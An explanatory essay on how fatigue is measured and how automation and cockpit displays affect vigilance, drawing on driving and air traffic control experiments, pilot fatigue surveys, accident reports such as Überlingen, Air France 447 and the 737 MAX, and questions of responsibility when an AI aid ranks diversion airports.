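An eye tracker can record eyelids and blinks without interrupting anyone. In *It´s Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues write that as people tire, they typically blink more often at first and later keep their eyes closed longer with each blink. Both changes raise PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyelids are closed. But people also blink more under stress, and in that study PERCLOS rose slightly just after an emergency in drivers who had shown no sign of getting tired.

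EEG is useful for tasks such as watching a screen, in which people do little that a researcher could score. Theta waves usually strengthen as people become drowsy, while beta waves weaken. The findings on alpha waves conflict. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which alpha was stronger in drowsy people and other research in which it was stronger in alert people.

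A reaction-time test measures alertness more directly. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (2020), Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues gave 13 students a standard version. For ten minutes, the students pressed the space bar as fast as they could whenever a red circle appeared, at random intervals of one to ten seconds. Responses slower than half a second usually count as *lapses*. The test is so dull that the researchers also used it to make the students less alert. Researchers therefore can't tell from a lapse whether someone is short of sleep, worn out by earlier work or bored by the test.

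People can rate how sleepy they feel on questionnaires such as the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale. Answering during a task interrupts it and may rouse the person, but people who answer afterwards have to rely on memory.

Combining measures of fatigue helps because they have different weaknesses. Stress makes people blink more, for example, but it shouldn't make them feel sleepy. If blink rate and self-rated sleepiness rise together, fatigue is more likely to be the cause than if only one rises.

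### Automated and manual driving

The 35-minute figure comes from an experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in 2016. UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, a report from the German insurers' accident research institute, describes how 60 people aged 18 to 87 drove on a simulated motorway. Half had a car that steered, braked and overtook by itself but could prompt the driver to take over. The researchers told these drivers that they didn't have to monitor the car constantly, and gave them nothing else to do. The other half drove by hand.

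Half the drivers in each condition had slept nearly eight hours on average. The rest had slept just under five hours and came to the simulator in the evening. Every five minutes, trained raters watched each driver on camera for a minute and counted signs of tiredness, such as yawns, fixed stares and long eyelid closures. They turned the counts into a score from 0 (alert) to 8 (extremely tired), with moderate tiredness starting at 3.

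| Time until half the drivers were moderately tired | Automated | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Slept about five hours | 20 to 25 minutes | About 40 minutes |
| Slept about eight hours | About 35 minutes | Not within the hour |

The top row gives a range because two accounts of the same experiment differ. UDV reports around 20 minutes, while Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues report 25 minutes in *Asleep behind the automated wheel*. Among rested drivers, the average score reached 3.3 after 35 minutes with automation but never exceeded 1.5 without it.

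The scale may exaggerate the difference because it counts an upright posture and two hands on the wheel as signs of alertness, and a hand supporting the head as a sign of tiredness. A driver who doesn't have to steer can slump and rest their chin on a hand while wide awake. The raters also belonged to the team that ran the sessions, so they probably knew who had automation. But posture can't explain why several of the drivers with automation closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep.

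The drive ended with heavy rain. The automated car signalled its driver to take over, and about five seconds later the car in front braked hard. Nine in ten drivers switched off the automation within 6 to 7 seconds, and they dealt with the braking car about as well as the manual drivers. But they needed 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than manual drivers. Tiredness may not account for all of this delay, because the manual drivers were already in control and had been following the traffic. UDV nevertheless recommends that automated drives last no more than 15 minutes if the driver has nothing else to do.

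Pilots may tire more slowly than these drivers because they talk to a colleague and to controllers, and check fuel and weather. A bigger problem with applying the result to AI displays is that the experiment shows what happens when automation takes over the driving, whereas an AI display would be added to an airline cockpit where an autopilot already does most of the flying.

### A letter task and a quiz

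Jarosch and colleagues came closer to testing a display by keeping the automation the same and changing what people did on a tablet. Fifty-six BMW employees took two rides in a simulated automated car, with a break in between. On one ride, the tablet showed a single letter that changed every 10 to 15 seconds, and they had to touch the screen whenever it was a lower-case p rather than a q, d or capital P. On the other ride, they answered quiz questions. Each ride led to an emergency after 25 minutes, when the driver had to take over.

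During the letter task, people rated themselves increasingly sleepy, blinked more often and for longer, and had their eyes closed more of the time. Their sleepiness ratings did not change significantly during the quiz. People tend to blink less while reading, which may explain some of the difference in the eye measurements but not the difference in the ratings. So a task on a screen can affect how soon people tire even when the automation stays the same.

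The sleepier drivers took over as well as the others:

| Average time to take over | After the letter task | After the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Accident ahead | 2.65 seconds | 3.14 seconds |
| Sensor failure in a bend | 2.47 seconds | 2.31 seconds |

Neither difference was significant, and one driver crashed after each task. However, the car told the drivers when to act, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice a problem without a warning, which is when fatigue should do the most harm. Clegg and colleagues had likewise found no delay at 5am when a conspicuous alarm announced a fault. Jarosch and colleagues also suspect that longer rides would have affected the takeovers.

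The quiz was more interesting than the letters and required more thought, so the comparison can't show whether pilots would stay alert longer with a table of airports or with a conversational aid that gave the same facts.

### Giving work back to drowsy controllers

If supervision makes people drowsy, a system could detect this and give them more to do. Di Flumeri and colleagues built such a system for air traffic control and tested it with 14 professional Italian controllers. In each 45-minute session, the controllers supervised about 100 simulated aircraft around Munich airport. At the highest level of automation, software managed the traffic and the controllers stepped in only if two aircraft were in danger of getting too close.

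The system worked in a loop:

1. Before the test, each controller wore 15 electrodes and watched traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers asked two questions in the first five minutes to keep the controller alert. An algorithm then learned which brain rhythms distinguished those five minutes from the last five.
2. During the test, the system removed blinks and other interference from the signal and measured theta, alpha and beta waves in overlapping two-second windows.
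3. It multiplied each measurement *f* by a weight *w* from the calibration and added a constant *b*:

   vigilance score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*.

A vigilance score near 1 indicated a state like the one at the start of the calibration, and a score near 0 indicated a state like the one at the end. The system averaged the scores over 30 seconds to smooth them. Every five minutes, it checked whether the controller's vigilance had been mostly low. If so, it reduced the automation, and the controller had to accept incoming aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand, and answer questions about the traffic. While automation was low, the system used an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft the controller had not looked at for as long as it took to fly 1.5 nautical miles, which is about 22 seconds at 250 knots. When vigilance recovered, the system restored full automation at the next five-minute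 check.

Each controller worked one session with this system and one with full automation throughout. The average vigilance score was 0.51 with the system and 0.42 with full automation. Controllers spent 39 percent of the session in low vigilance with the system, compared with 60 percent under full automation. From the first five minutes to the last five, their scores fell by 21 percent with the system and 50 percent without it.

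The change of task may partly explain these scores. The algorithm had learned from people who were only watching, so a controller who started clicking and answering questions might score higher without being less tired. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with the system, after about four seconds instead of five. But when automation was low, they had to accept each new aircraft by hand, which gave them a reason to look at it.

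The researchers could not compare how well the controllers managed traffic, because full automation left them almost nothing to do. They also did not test a version that reduced automation at random times, though they recommend doing so. Without that comparison, they cannot rule out that regular spells of manual work would help just as much, without electrodes. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, an Italian company, and had patented the algorithm, so an independent test would be especially valuable.

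The loop is also slow. A controller who became drowsy just after one check would keep full automation for almost five minutes, during which about five more aircraft would arrive at the simulated rate of 60 an hour. Checking more often would shorten the wait but could make the display switch back and forth. The electrodes may be easier to improve. Sebastiani and colleagues found that two electrodes could track changes in vigilance only slightly less accurately than a larger set.

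### Hiding alerts from busy controllers

Three years earlier, several of the same researchers had built a system for the opposite problem, high workload. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) used EEG to detect it in 12 student controllers in Toulouse. When a student's workload score passed a personal threshold, the system showed only critical alerts and hid aircraft that were neither in the student's sector nor about to cross it. It also highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio and drew a shrinking box around aircraft at risk of collision.

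The students worked through two 15-minute scenarios in which traffic went from easy to hard, with the adaptive display available in only one. As intended, the display came on more often in hard traffic. In hard traffic, the students' workload scores were lower when the display was available. They also completed actions on the screen faster over the whole scenario, but their own workload ratings were not significantly lower (p = 0.068).

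The performance measure was how long students took to complete actions such as handing an aircraft to the next sector. It did not show whether they missed anything because the display had hidden it, so a student could get an excellent score by working quickly with incomplete information.

The system can also misjudge workload. In the calibration data, the algorithm distinguished easy from hard traffic with an average accuracy of 75 percent. Some errors would hide information from a controller who had time to read it, and others would leave a busy controller with a full screen. The live system averaged its readings over 30 seconds, which should have made it more reliable, but Aricò and colleagues do not report how often it was right during the test.

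Theta waves alone don't distinguish drowsiness from high workload. If a system mistook drowsiness for overload, it would remove information from a pilot who was already paying too little attention. Alpha waves might help to separate the two, but relying on them is risky because the findings on alpha conflict.

Even a perfect measure of workload wouldn't show which alerts matter. On American Airlines Flight 1400, the crew had a warning light for a stuck valve before the engine fire alarm. If they had been busy, a filter that classed the light as minor could have hidden it. The crew would then have had no reason to open the checklist, and no way to know whether the filter had hidden an alert or there was none to show.

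A designer could reduce this risk by dimming minor alerts instead of removing them, or by showing how many the system has hidden. The filter should also never hide data that contradict the aid's recommendation. These precautions would put some clutter back on the screen, so an experiment would have to test whether the display still reduced workload.

### What tired pilots and workers report

Surveys can give some idea of how common fatigue is in service. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, commissioned one from the consultancy Baines Simmons. EconoTimes' *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported* (2026) describes a voluntary online poll that ran from 4 August to 7 September 2026 and drew 7,198 responses to its central questions. The most widely reported result, published in October, was that 76.8 percent of pilots had experienced microsleeps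 in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The figure in the association's previous survey was 75 percent, according to ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023).

The wording of the survey question makes the result less dramatic. The question combined microsleeps with "head nodding, or fought to keep your eyes open", according to Leff (2026) in *Study Says 77% Of Airline Pilots Fall Asleep In The Cockpit*, so a pilot who struggled to stay awake but never slept would count. *Survey* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than three in four pilots fell asleep on duty, which the question can't establish. Israel National News' *Risk in the skies* (2026) describes the symptoms more accurately as drowsiness or brief, unplanned sleep.

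The pilots chose whether to take part, and those who had struggled to stay awake may have been keener to respond. If they were twice as likely to respond as other pilots, the true share would be about 62 percent:

(2 × 0.62) ÷ (2 × 0.62 + 0.38) ≈ 0.77.

This would still be a serious problem, but nobody knows how large the bias was or whether it was in this direction. One episode in four weeks was enough to count toward the 77 percent, so the figure doesn't mean that 77 percent of flights had a sleepy pilot.

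The survey offers no evidence that AI displays tire pilots. Comparable aids for airliners are still in trials, so few of these pilots can have used one at work. Leff reports differences between types of airline and between countries. At low-cost airlines, 34.1 percent of pilots reported five or more episodes, compared with 19.6 percent at network airlines.

Schedules are a more obvious cause of fatigue. Leff also summarises a field study published in 2020 that followed 392 aircrew with sleep diaries, wrist monitors and sleepiness ratings. The estimated chance of high fatigue at the start of descent was 15 percent on daytime duties and 34 percent on night duties. A comparison of two displays could therefore easily mislead if one group of pilots flew more nights.

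A March 2026 survey of 1,488 US workers covered fatigue from supervising AI more directly, but the respondents were not a sample of pilots. People who supervise a lot of AI may also have more work or longer hours, and a single survey can't separate these causes. People can also judge whether they are tired more easily than why, and being asked about AI may lead them to blame it. To measure the effect of displays, researchers would have to give people the same work and vary only how the AI presents it.

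### An experiment on displays and fatigue in pilots

No published study seems to have varied an AI display and tracked when pilots begin to tire. An experimenter could do this by having two-pilot airline crews fly a four-hour simulated night flight three times, at least a week apart. Each crew would see a plain table of airports on one flight, the same table with coloured hints on another, and the table with a continuously updated ranking on another. The order would vary between crews, and every flight would start at the same hour. The pilots would wear wrist monitors beforehand so that the experimenter could postpone a flight if either pilot had slept badly.

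The main outcome would be the time from take-off until either pilot became tired, as defined in advance. For example, a pilot might count as tired when eyelid closure had stayed at twice that pilot's rested level for five minutes and the pilot reported feeling sleepy at the next half-hourly question. The analysis would have to count crews who never met the definition as still alert after four hours, because dropping them would make a display that kept most crews awake look worse than it was.

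Measurements taken during the flight could still differ just because the displays gave pilots different things to do, as in the controllers' test. After landing, every pilot should therefore do the same reaction-time test and the same fault-finding task on a plain screen. Earle and colleagues used a puzzle in this way after their life-support sessions. If pilots who had flown with the ranking did worse on these tasks, what was on the screen during the tasks could not explain the difference.

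Near the end of each crew's last flight, the aid would also make a mistake that the pilots could catch by checking the other data. The experimenter would record which data they checked and whether they caught the mistake. The mistake should come only in the last flight, since a crew that had already caught one would probably check more carefully afterwards.

Such an experiment would be expensive. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between two displays at the usual 0.05 threshold, the approximate number of crews is

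7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ difference to detect)².

To use invented numbers, if the differences between displays had a standard deviation of 30 minutes from crew to crew, detecting an average difference of 15 minutes would take 7.85 × 2², or about 32 crews. With three flights each, they would need 384 hours in the simulator, which may be one reason nobody has run the experiment.

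## Accident investigations of overloaded and contradictory displays

Pilots in a simulator know they are safe, so official accident reports are the best record of how crews handle confusing displays in real danger. The aircraft in these reports had no AI, only conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. But some of these systems did the same job as an AI decision aid, and crews had to decide quickly whether to believe them.

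### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, orders a climb or a descent. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, gives a timeline of the last 50 seconds:

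| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent because of crossing traffic | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb just as the crew starts down | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
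| 13 | | Crew reports the descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev crew had noticed that TCAS and the controller contradicted each other. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out twice that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller.

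This was a reasonable inference from what the crew knew. The controller had mentioned the traffic, sounded urgent and repeated his order, so he seemed to understand the whole situation. But he didn't know about either TCAS order, and he told the crew that the Boeing was on their right when it was on their left. The BFU suggests that the instructor may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite order. A pilot who didn't know this would see the TCAS and controller's orders as two opinions about the same danger, and wouldn't realise that descending meant following the Boeing down.

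Pittorie and colleagues describe a tendency to follow the more alarming source, but that was no help here because both sources reported the same danger. It probably mattered more that the controller spoke first, though only seven seconds before TCAS. BFU assumes that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if he had not already ordered a descent.

The crew's documents also gave conflicting guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup", which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. International rules left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

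The controller was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nothing on his screen showed that the alert was off, and he didn't realise it, so the missing warning looked to him like safe traffic.

In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to require this in November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, holds that only fundamentals such as avoiding the ground take priority over a TCAS order, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

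The rule that pilots should follow TCAS over a controller makes sense even if controllers are sometimes right, because a crew that disobeys TCAS also undermines the other crew's avoidance maneuver. TCAS could reverse its orders when a crew disobeyed, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals, and those conditions were never met while both aircraft were descending. A similar rule would be harder to justify for an aid that recommends airports, because no second aircraft depends on the crew's obedience. The crew also usually has minutes to check the recommendation and may have information that the aid lacks.

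### A stall warning that stopped at the wrong time

The crew of Air France Flight 447 first had to work out what was wrong, so a rule about whom to obey would not have helped them. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

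At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust. The airspeed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying raised the nose, and a stall warning sounded briefly twice. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other pilot said they had lost the speeds. He was right, but neither pilot called for the procedure for this failure.

The ECAM failure screen did not help the pilots make the connection. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Its messages also replaced each other quickly as their priorities changed. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning and may have made that warning harder to pick out.

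The main stall warning began at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot flying instead applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed they were going too fast, partly because he associated the shaking of a stall with excessive speed.

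He may also have been following the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show where to point the nose. The bars had disappeared when the speeds became unreliable, and they returned by themselves just before the warning. Their return made them look valid, but they now indicated that the crew should raise the nose, while the spoken warning meant they should lower it.

The stall warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning depended on measurements of the wings' angle to the oncoming air, which the computers rejected whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by whether the warning stopped would have learned to raise the nose, which was the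 wrong response. The captain returned to the cockpit at about the time the warning first stopped, so he had little chance of making sense of it. The recordings ended less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA noted that other pilots had also tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false in earlier incidents with unreliable speeds. It recommended that regulators study a dedicated message for this kind of failure, a visual stall alert and a warning that keeps working at very low speeds. It also recommended reviewing when the flight director should return. The changes it lists as made by July 2012 were mostly new probes, directives on their use and extra training, so the displays' weaknesses took longer to address than the faulty parts.

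### One bad sensor on the 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a sensor on the left of the nose gave a false reading of the angle at which the wings met the air. The computers used that angle to correct the airspeed and altitude as well as to detect a stall, so the Lion Air pilots faced several symptoms at once:

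| What the pilots noticed | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| The left control column shook | The aircraft was about to stall |
| An "IAS DISAGREE" message | An airspeed reading was wrong |
| An "ALT DISAGREE" message | An altitude reading was wrong |
| A "FEEL DIFF PRESS" light | A hydraulic fault affected the feel of the controls |
| The nose kept going down | The motor that adjusts the tail had a fault |

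The last symptom came from MCAS, a program that moved the tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could have pointed to the real fault. The alert did not work on this aircraft because Boeing's software had mistakenly tied it to an optional gauge that Lion Air had not bought.

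The control column began to shake at take-off. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS started lowering the nose. The captain countered it more than 20 times with a switch on his control column, but each time MCAS started again a few seconds later. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the power to the tail motor and continued to Jakarta with the control column still shaking. So recovery was possible despite the symptoms, although that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing had told pilots about the problem, also switched off the power, but by then they were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS lowered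 the nose again.

The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the Lion Air crew could not effectively manage the combination of alerts, repeated nose-down movements and radio calls. In a separate report that year, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the nose went down by itself, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The board recommended that manufacturers take account of all the alerts a failure might cause, and that regulators set standards for tools that show crews more clearly what has failed and what to deal with first. An AI aid might do this well, but a convincing test would need to include the same alerts and distractions.

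The US regulator cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. The alert that tells pilots the sensors disagree now works on every aircraft. A US law of December 2022 also requires another source of angle data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

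### Fifty minutes of messages on Qantas 32

The Qantas crew in 2010 had a much longer list of failures, but they also had time. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the official Australian report, describes how an engine burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Debris damaged about 650 wires, which caused many systems to fail or stop reporting properly.

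The first ECAM message was about an overheating turbine. The procedure was to set the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, a fire warning appeared for a second or two. The screen then went back to the overheat message and restarted the 30-second wait. After shutting the engine down, the pilots discharged its two fire extinguishers but got no confirmation that either had worked.

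The crew established that the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, and decided to circle near Singapore while they worked through the messages. They asked the controller for about 30 minutes to do this, but needed about 50. They frequently reviewed the decision to circle and checked the remaining fuel.

The crew got some of their best information from outside the list. The second officer went into the cabin, where a passenger who was also a Qantas pilot showed him a tail-camera view of fuel streaming from the left wing. He confirmed the leak through a window. When more fuel messages appeared, the crew decided not to transfer any more fuel because they did not know whether the system was intact. According to an earlier NASA account, the pilots eventually set the list aside, but the ATSB reported that they completed the procedures, using their judgement about the fuel.

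The pilots entered nine failed systems into their landing software, which added a safety margin for each. It returned "no result" because the landing distance it calculated was longer than the runway. After the pilots entered the aircraft's actual weight, the software showed that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. They landed about an hour and three quarters after the engine failure and stopped roughly 150 metres from the end of the runway. If they had accepted the first output as final, they might have rejected a suitable runway.

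On the final approach, two urgent alerts warned that the aircraft was getting too slow for its flight path. The captain had already seen a great many messages, but he still responded to both alerts by adding thrust. A stall warning followed just before touchdown. Airbus later found that all three warnings were genuine.

The conflict between sources continued on the ground. The pilots had switched off all the engines, and most of their displays had gone blank. The fire commander told them that one engine was still running. The first officer replied that they had already shut it down, but the commander was right, and stopping the engine took about three hours.

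Unlike the other crews, this one had five pilots in the cockpit, good weather and a working autopilot. The ATSB judged that the captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly without the other three pilots, although they might have needed longer. The changes in its summary concern the engine, including better control of faulty parts and software that shuts the engine down before a turbine disc can spin too fast. The safe landing is therefore better evidence that time and teamwork help than that long lists of messages do.

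### The warning that said "pull up"

The ground proximity warning system, a much simpler alert, has a better record. It was developed because an alarming number of crews flew working jets into the ground in the 1960s, and the United States made it compulsory for airliners in 1974. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system combined a radar altimeter with a calculation of trends. It could give seven different warnings, for example about a fast descent or rapidly approaching ground.

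They cite a 2006 report by Sabatini that says no passenger had died in such an accident on a large airliner in the US since 1974. This is too strong, because in 1978 a National Airlines Boeing 727 descended into a bay on its approach to Pensacola, Florida, and three passengers drowned. The warning had sounded, but the flight engineer turned it off. The captain thought it had stopped because he had slowed the descent, so the silence misled him, as it did the pilot of Air France 447.

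Accidents of this kind became much rarer. The system was probably responsible for much of the decline, but controllers also received automatic low-altitude alerts in the 1970s, so comparing the years before and after can't show exactly how much. The system's main advantage is that the danger has one usual response. A pilot who hears "pull up" doesn't need to diagnose anything first, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. An aid that recommends an airport has neither advantage, because the right choice depends on many facts and a needless diversion is expensive.

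Pilots took time to trust even this alert. The original system measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so it could miss a steep mountain ahead. An improved version in the 1990s addressed this.

Miller and colleagues call the system a simple form of AI, although it runs on fixed rules. In their survey of 220 pilots, 52 percent said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks. The survey's introduction had given the improved ground warning as an example of AI, so some of the pilots may have been expressing trust in a device they had used for years, not in a language model or a ranking of airports.

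### What accident reports cannot show

Suppose a warning sounds in 100 emergencies, and 99 crews respond to it and land safely while one crashes. The long official report on that crash would describe a warning that failed, and readers couldn't tell from it that the warning was worth having.

Investigators can study flights on which crews coped with a failure, but crews do not always report these fully. BEA examined earlier flights on which airspeed readings had failed and found that none of the known events had involved a serious departure from the flight path. But pilots' reports often left out how severe the incident had been. Investigators therefore cannot tell how many of the crews who coped were helped by the display and how many were hindered by it.

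Accident reports are also weak evidence about what a different display would have done. BFU assumes that the Tupolev crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had kept quiet, and BEA writes that the flight director may have influenced the pilot. Both are informed judgements, but nobody can test them by rerunning the flights. Several things also usually went wrong at once, so it is hard to say how much any one change would have helped. At Überlingen, a second controller, a working telephone or a clearer manual might each have prevented the collision.

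Flight recordings are also incomplete. The Air France recorder stored the airspeed shown on the left display but not on the right, where the pilot flying sat. It also did not store the positions of the flight director's bars, so BEA had to reconstruct them. BEA recommended cameras that film the instruments, though these would not show what the pilot noticed.

Investigators can also disagree about the same flight. Ethiopia's final report attributed the false sensor reading on the 737 MAX to electrical faults. The US board thought a bird had probably hit the sensor, and complained that the report said too little about the crew's performance. Blame is a separate question, and BFU's report states that assigning it was not its purpose.

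These cases provide little evidence about fatigue. The conflict at Überlingen lasted less than a minute and the Air France emergency less than five, which is too short for reading a display to cause fatigue. The Qantas crew worked long enough to become tired, but they had all reported being adequately rested beforehand, and their safe landing does not show how tired they were by the end.

There is even less evidence on newer aids. Garmin Autoland has been used in one real emergency, the Colorado landing. One case is not enough to tell whether other crews would also leave the system on, or whether a display that let them correct the mistaken radio message separately would have worked better.

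A simulator experiment could test some of these possibilities by recreating the Air France failure and giving half the crews the original stall warning and the other half one that never cuts out. The crews must not know what is coming, because BEA found that familiar exercises do not reproduce the startle that helped to overwhelm the real pilots. This would be difficult to arrange, since most airline pilots have already studied the accident.

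## Responsibility when an AI shapes a life-or-death choice

The BFU did not assign blame for the Überlingen collision, but courts, airlines and bereaved families usually want to know who was responsible. An AI aid makes responsibility harder to settle, because its designers make part of the decision long before the flight.

Suppose a passenger on a night flight has a suspected heart attack. An aid scores the nearby airports out of ten for flight time, weather, hospital access and cost to the airline. It ranks them by the weighted sum of their scores and shows the captain the list. The captain makes the final choice. With invented scores, the airports compare like this:

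| Airport | Flight time | Weather | Hospital access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the nearest | 10 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| B, close to a heart unit | 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| C, the airline's base | 5 | 9 | 6 | 10 |

### What the designers have already decided

The winner depends on the weights:

| Weights for time, weather, hospital and cost | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent | **7.2** | 6.7 | 6.5 |
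| 30, 20, 40 and 10 percent | 5.8 | **7.5** | 6.7 |
| 30, 20, 20 and 30 percent | 6.0 | 6.1 | **7.5** |

Flight time and hospital access matter most to the patient. Bad weather endangers everyone on board, and the airline bears the cost. So the weights determine how much risk the other passengers take for the patient and how much the airline pays. In the last row, time and cost count equally. If one point of time stands for three minutes and one point of cost for €5,000, the formula treats three minutes of the patient's time as worth €5,000, even if the designers never discussed that price. They could avoid setting one by using cost only to choose between airports that are about equally good for the patient and equally safe for everyone else.

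The choice of columns also matters, because the patient still has to reach a hospital after landing. Suppose airport A is 20 minutes away by air and an hour's drive from a hospital that can treat a heart attack, while airport B is 32 minutes away and a ten-minute drive from one. The patient would reach treatment in 80 minutes through A and 42 minutes through B. A single column for time to treatment would make this obvious, while separate columns would require a busy captain to add up the times.

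Even a display without recommendations has to list the airports in some order. The hints display that Zhang and colleagues tested sorted them by flying time unless the pilot chose another column. In the simulated heart attack, pilots tended to consider only the first airport in the table, so a default order can influence the choice much as a recommendation would.

An aid can also leave out options, for example by hiding airports where the airline has no contract for ground services. Prejudice could have a similar effect. Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study said that many of their peers were biased against diverting to Africa, and that the bias was unwarranted in this case. A designer who shared this bias could build it into the hospital scores, and the captain would see only a low number. Scores based on good hospital data could instead help to correct the bias.

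Letting pilots change the criteria gives them more control, but it can also mislead them. Some pilots in the experiment relaxed criteria when the aid did not recommend the airport they favoured. Those who got that airport to the top of the recommendations took this as confirmation, although they had just changed the criteria to produce that result. One pilot couldn't get his preferred airport to the top, and this made him think further about his decision.

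The pilots disagreed about how much an aid should judge. One wanted it to stick to hard facts such as wind and fuel. Another wanted it to recognise when an emergency was serious enough to justify breaking a limit. Neither view clearly covers hospital access, which involves both a fact, the distance, and a judgement about whether the hospital is good enough for the patient.

### The captain's authority

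The simplest position is that the captain makes the decision and is therefore responsible for it. The law strongly supports this position. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* cites international rules that give the pilot in command final authority, and EU rules that make this pilot responsible for the safety of everyone on board. US rules are similar, and captains may break rules in an emergency. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper by the association and the international pilots' federation, holds that humans should keep full control and accountability.

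Giving the captain clear authority has practical advantages. The captain is on board, shares the danger and can reject a ranking that makes no sense. That authority also makes it harder for an airline to insist on the cheapest airport.

Other people can share responsibility for a decision that the captain has the authority to make. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent complied, while 25 percent made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The pilots had the same authority in both cases, so authority can't explain the difference. The people who designed such a checklist, or approved it for use, would share responsibility for the extra errors. This need not reduce the pilots' responsibility, because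 more than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of automation bias. A captain who flies to A without opening the available hospital information shows *weak* bias, which they regard as negligence. A captain who reads that the hospital can't treat heart attacks, but goes to A because it is ranked first, shows *strong* bias. They object to this deference because it interferes with the captain's autonomy and with the duty to exercise judgement when lives are at stake.

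This distinction helps assign blame only if the captain had access to the contrary evidence. If the display left out the fact that the heart unit closes at night, the captain may have shown neither kind of bias. The philosophers also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. Deference can also be sensible. If an aid has a better record than captains at estimating time to treatment, a captain who overrules it on a hunch puts the patient at risk. Deferring is wrong when the captain has good reason to think the aid has missed something.

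### The nearest person to blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. One of Elish's examples is Air France 447.

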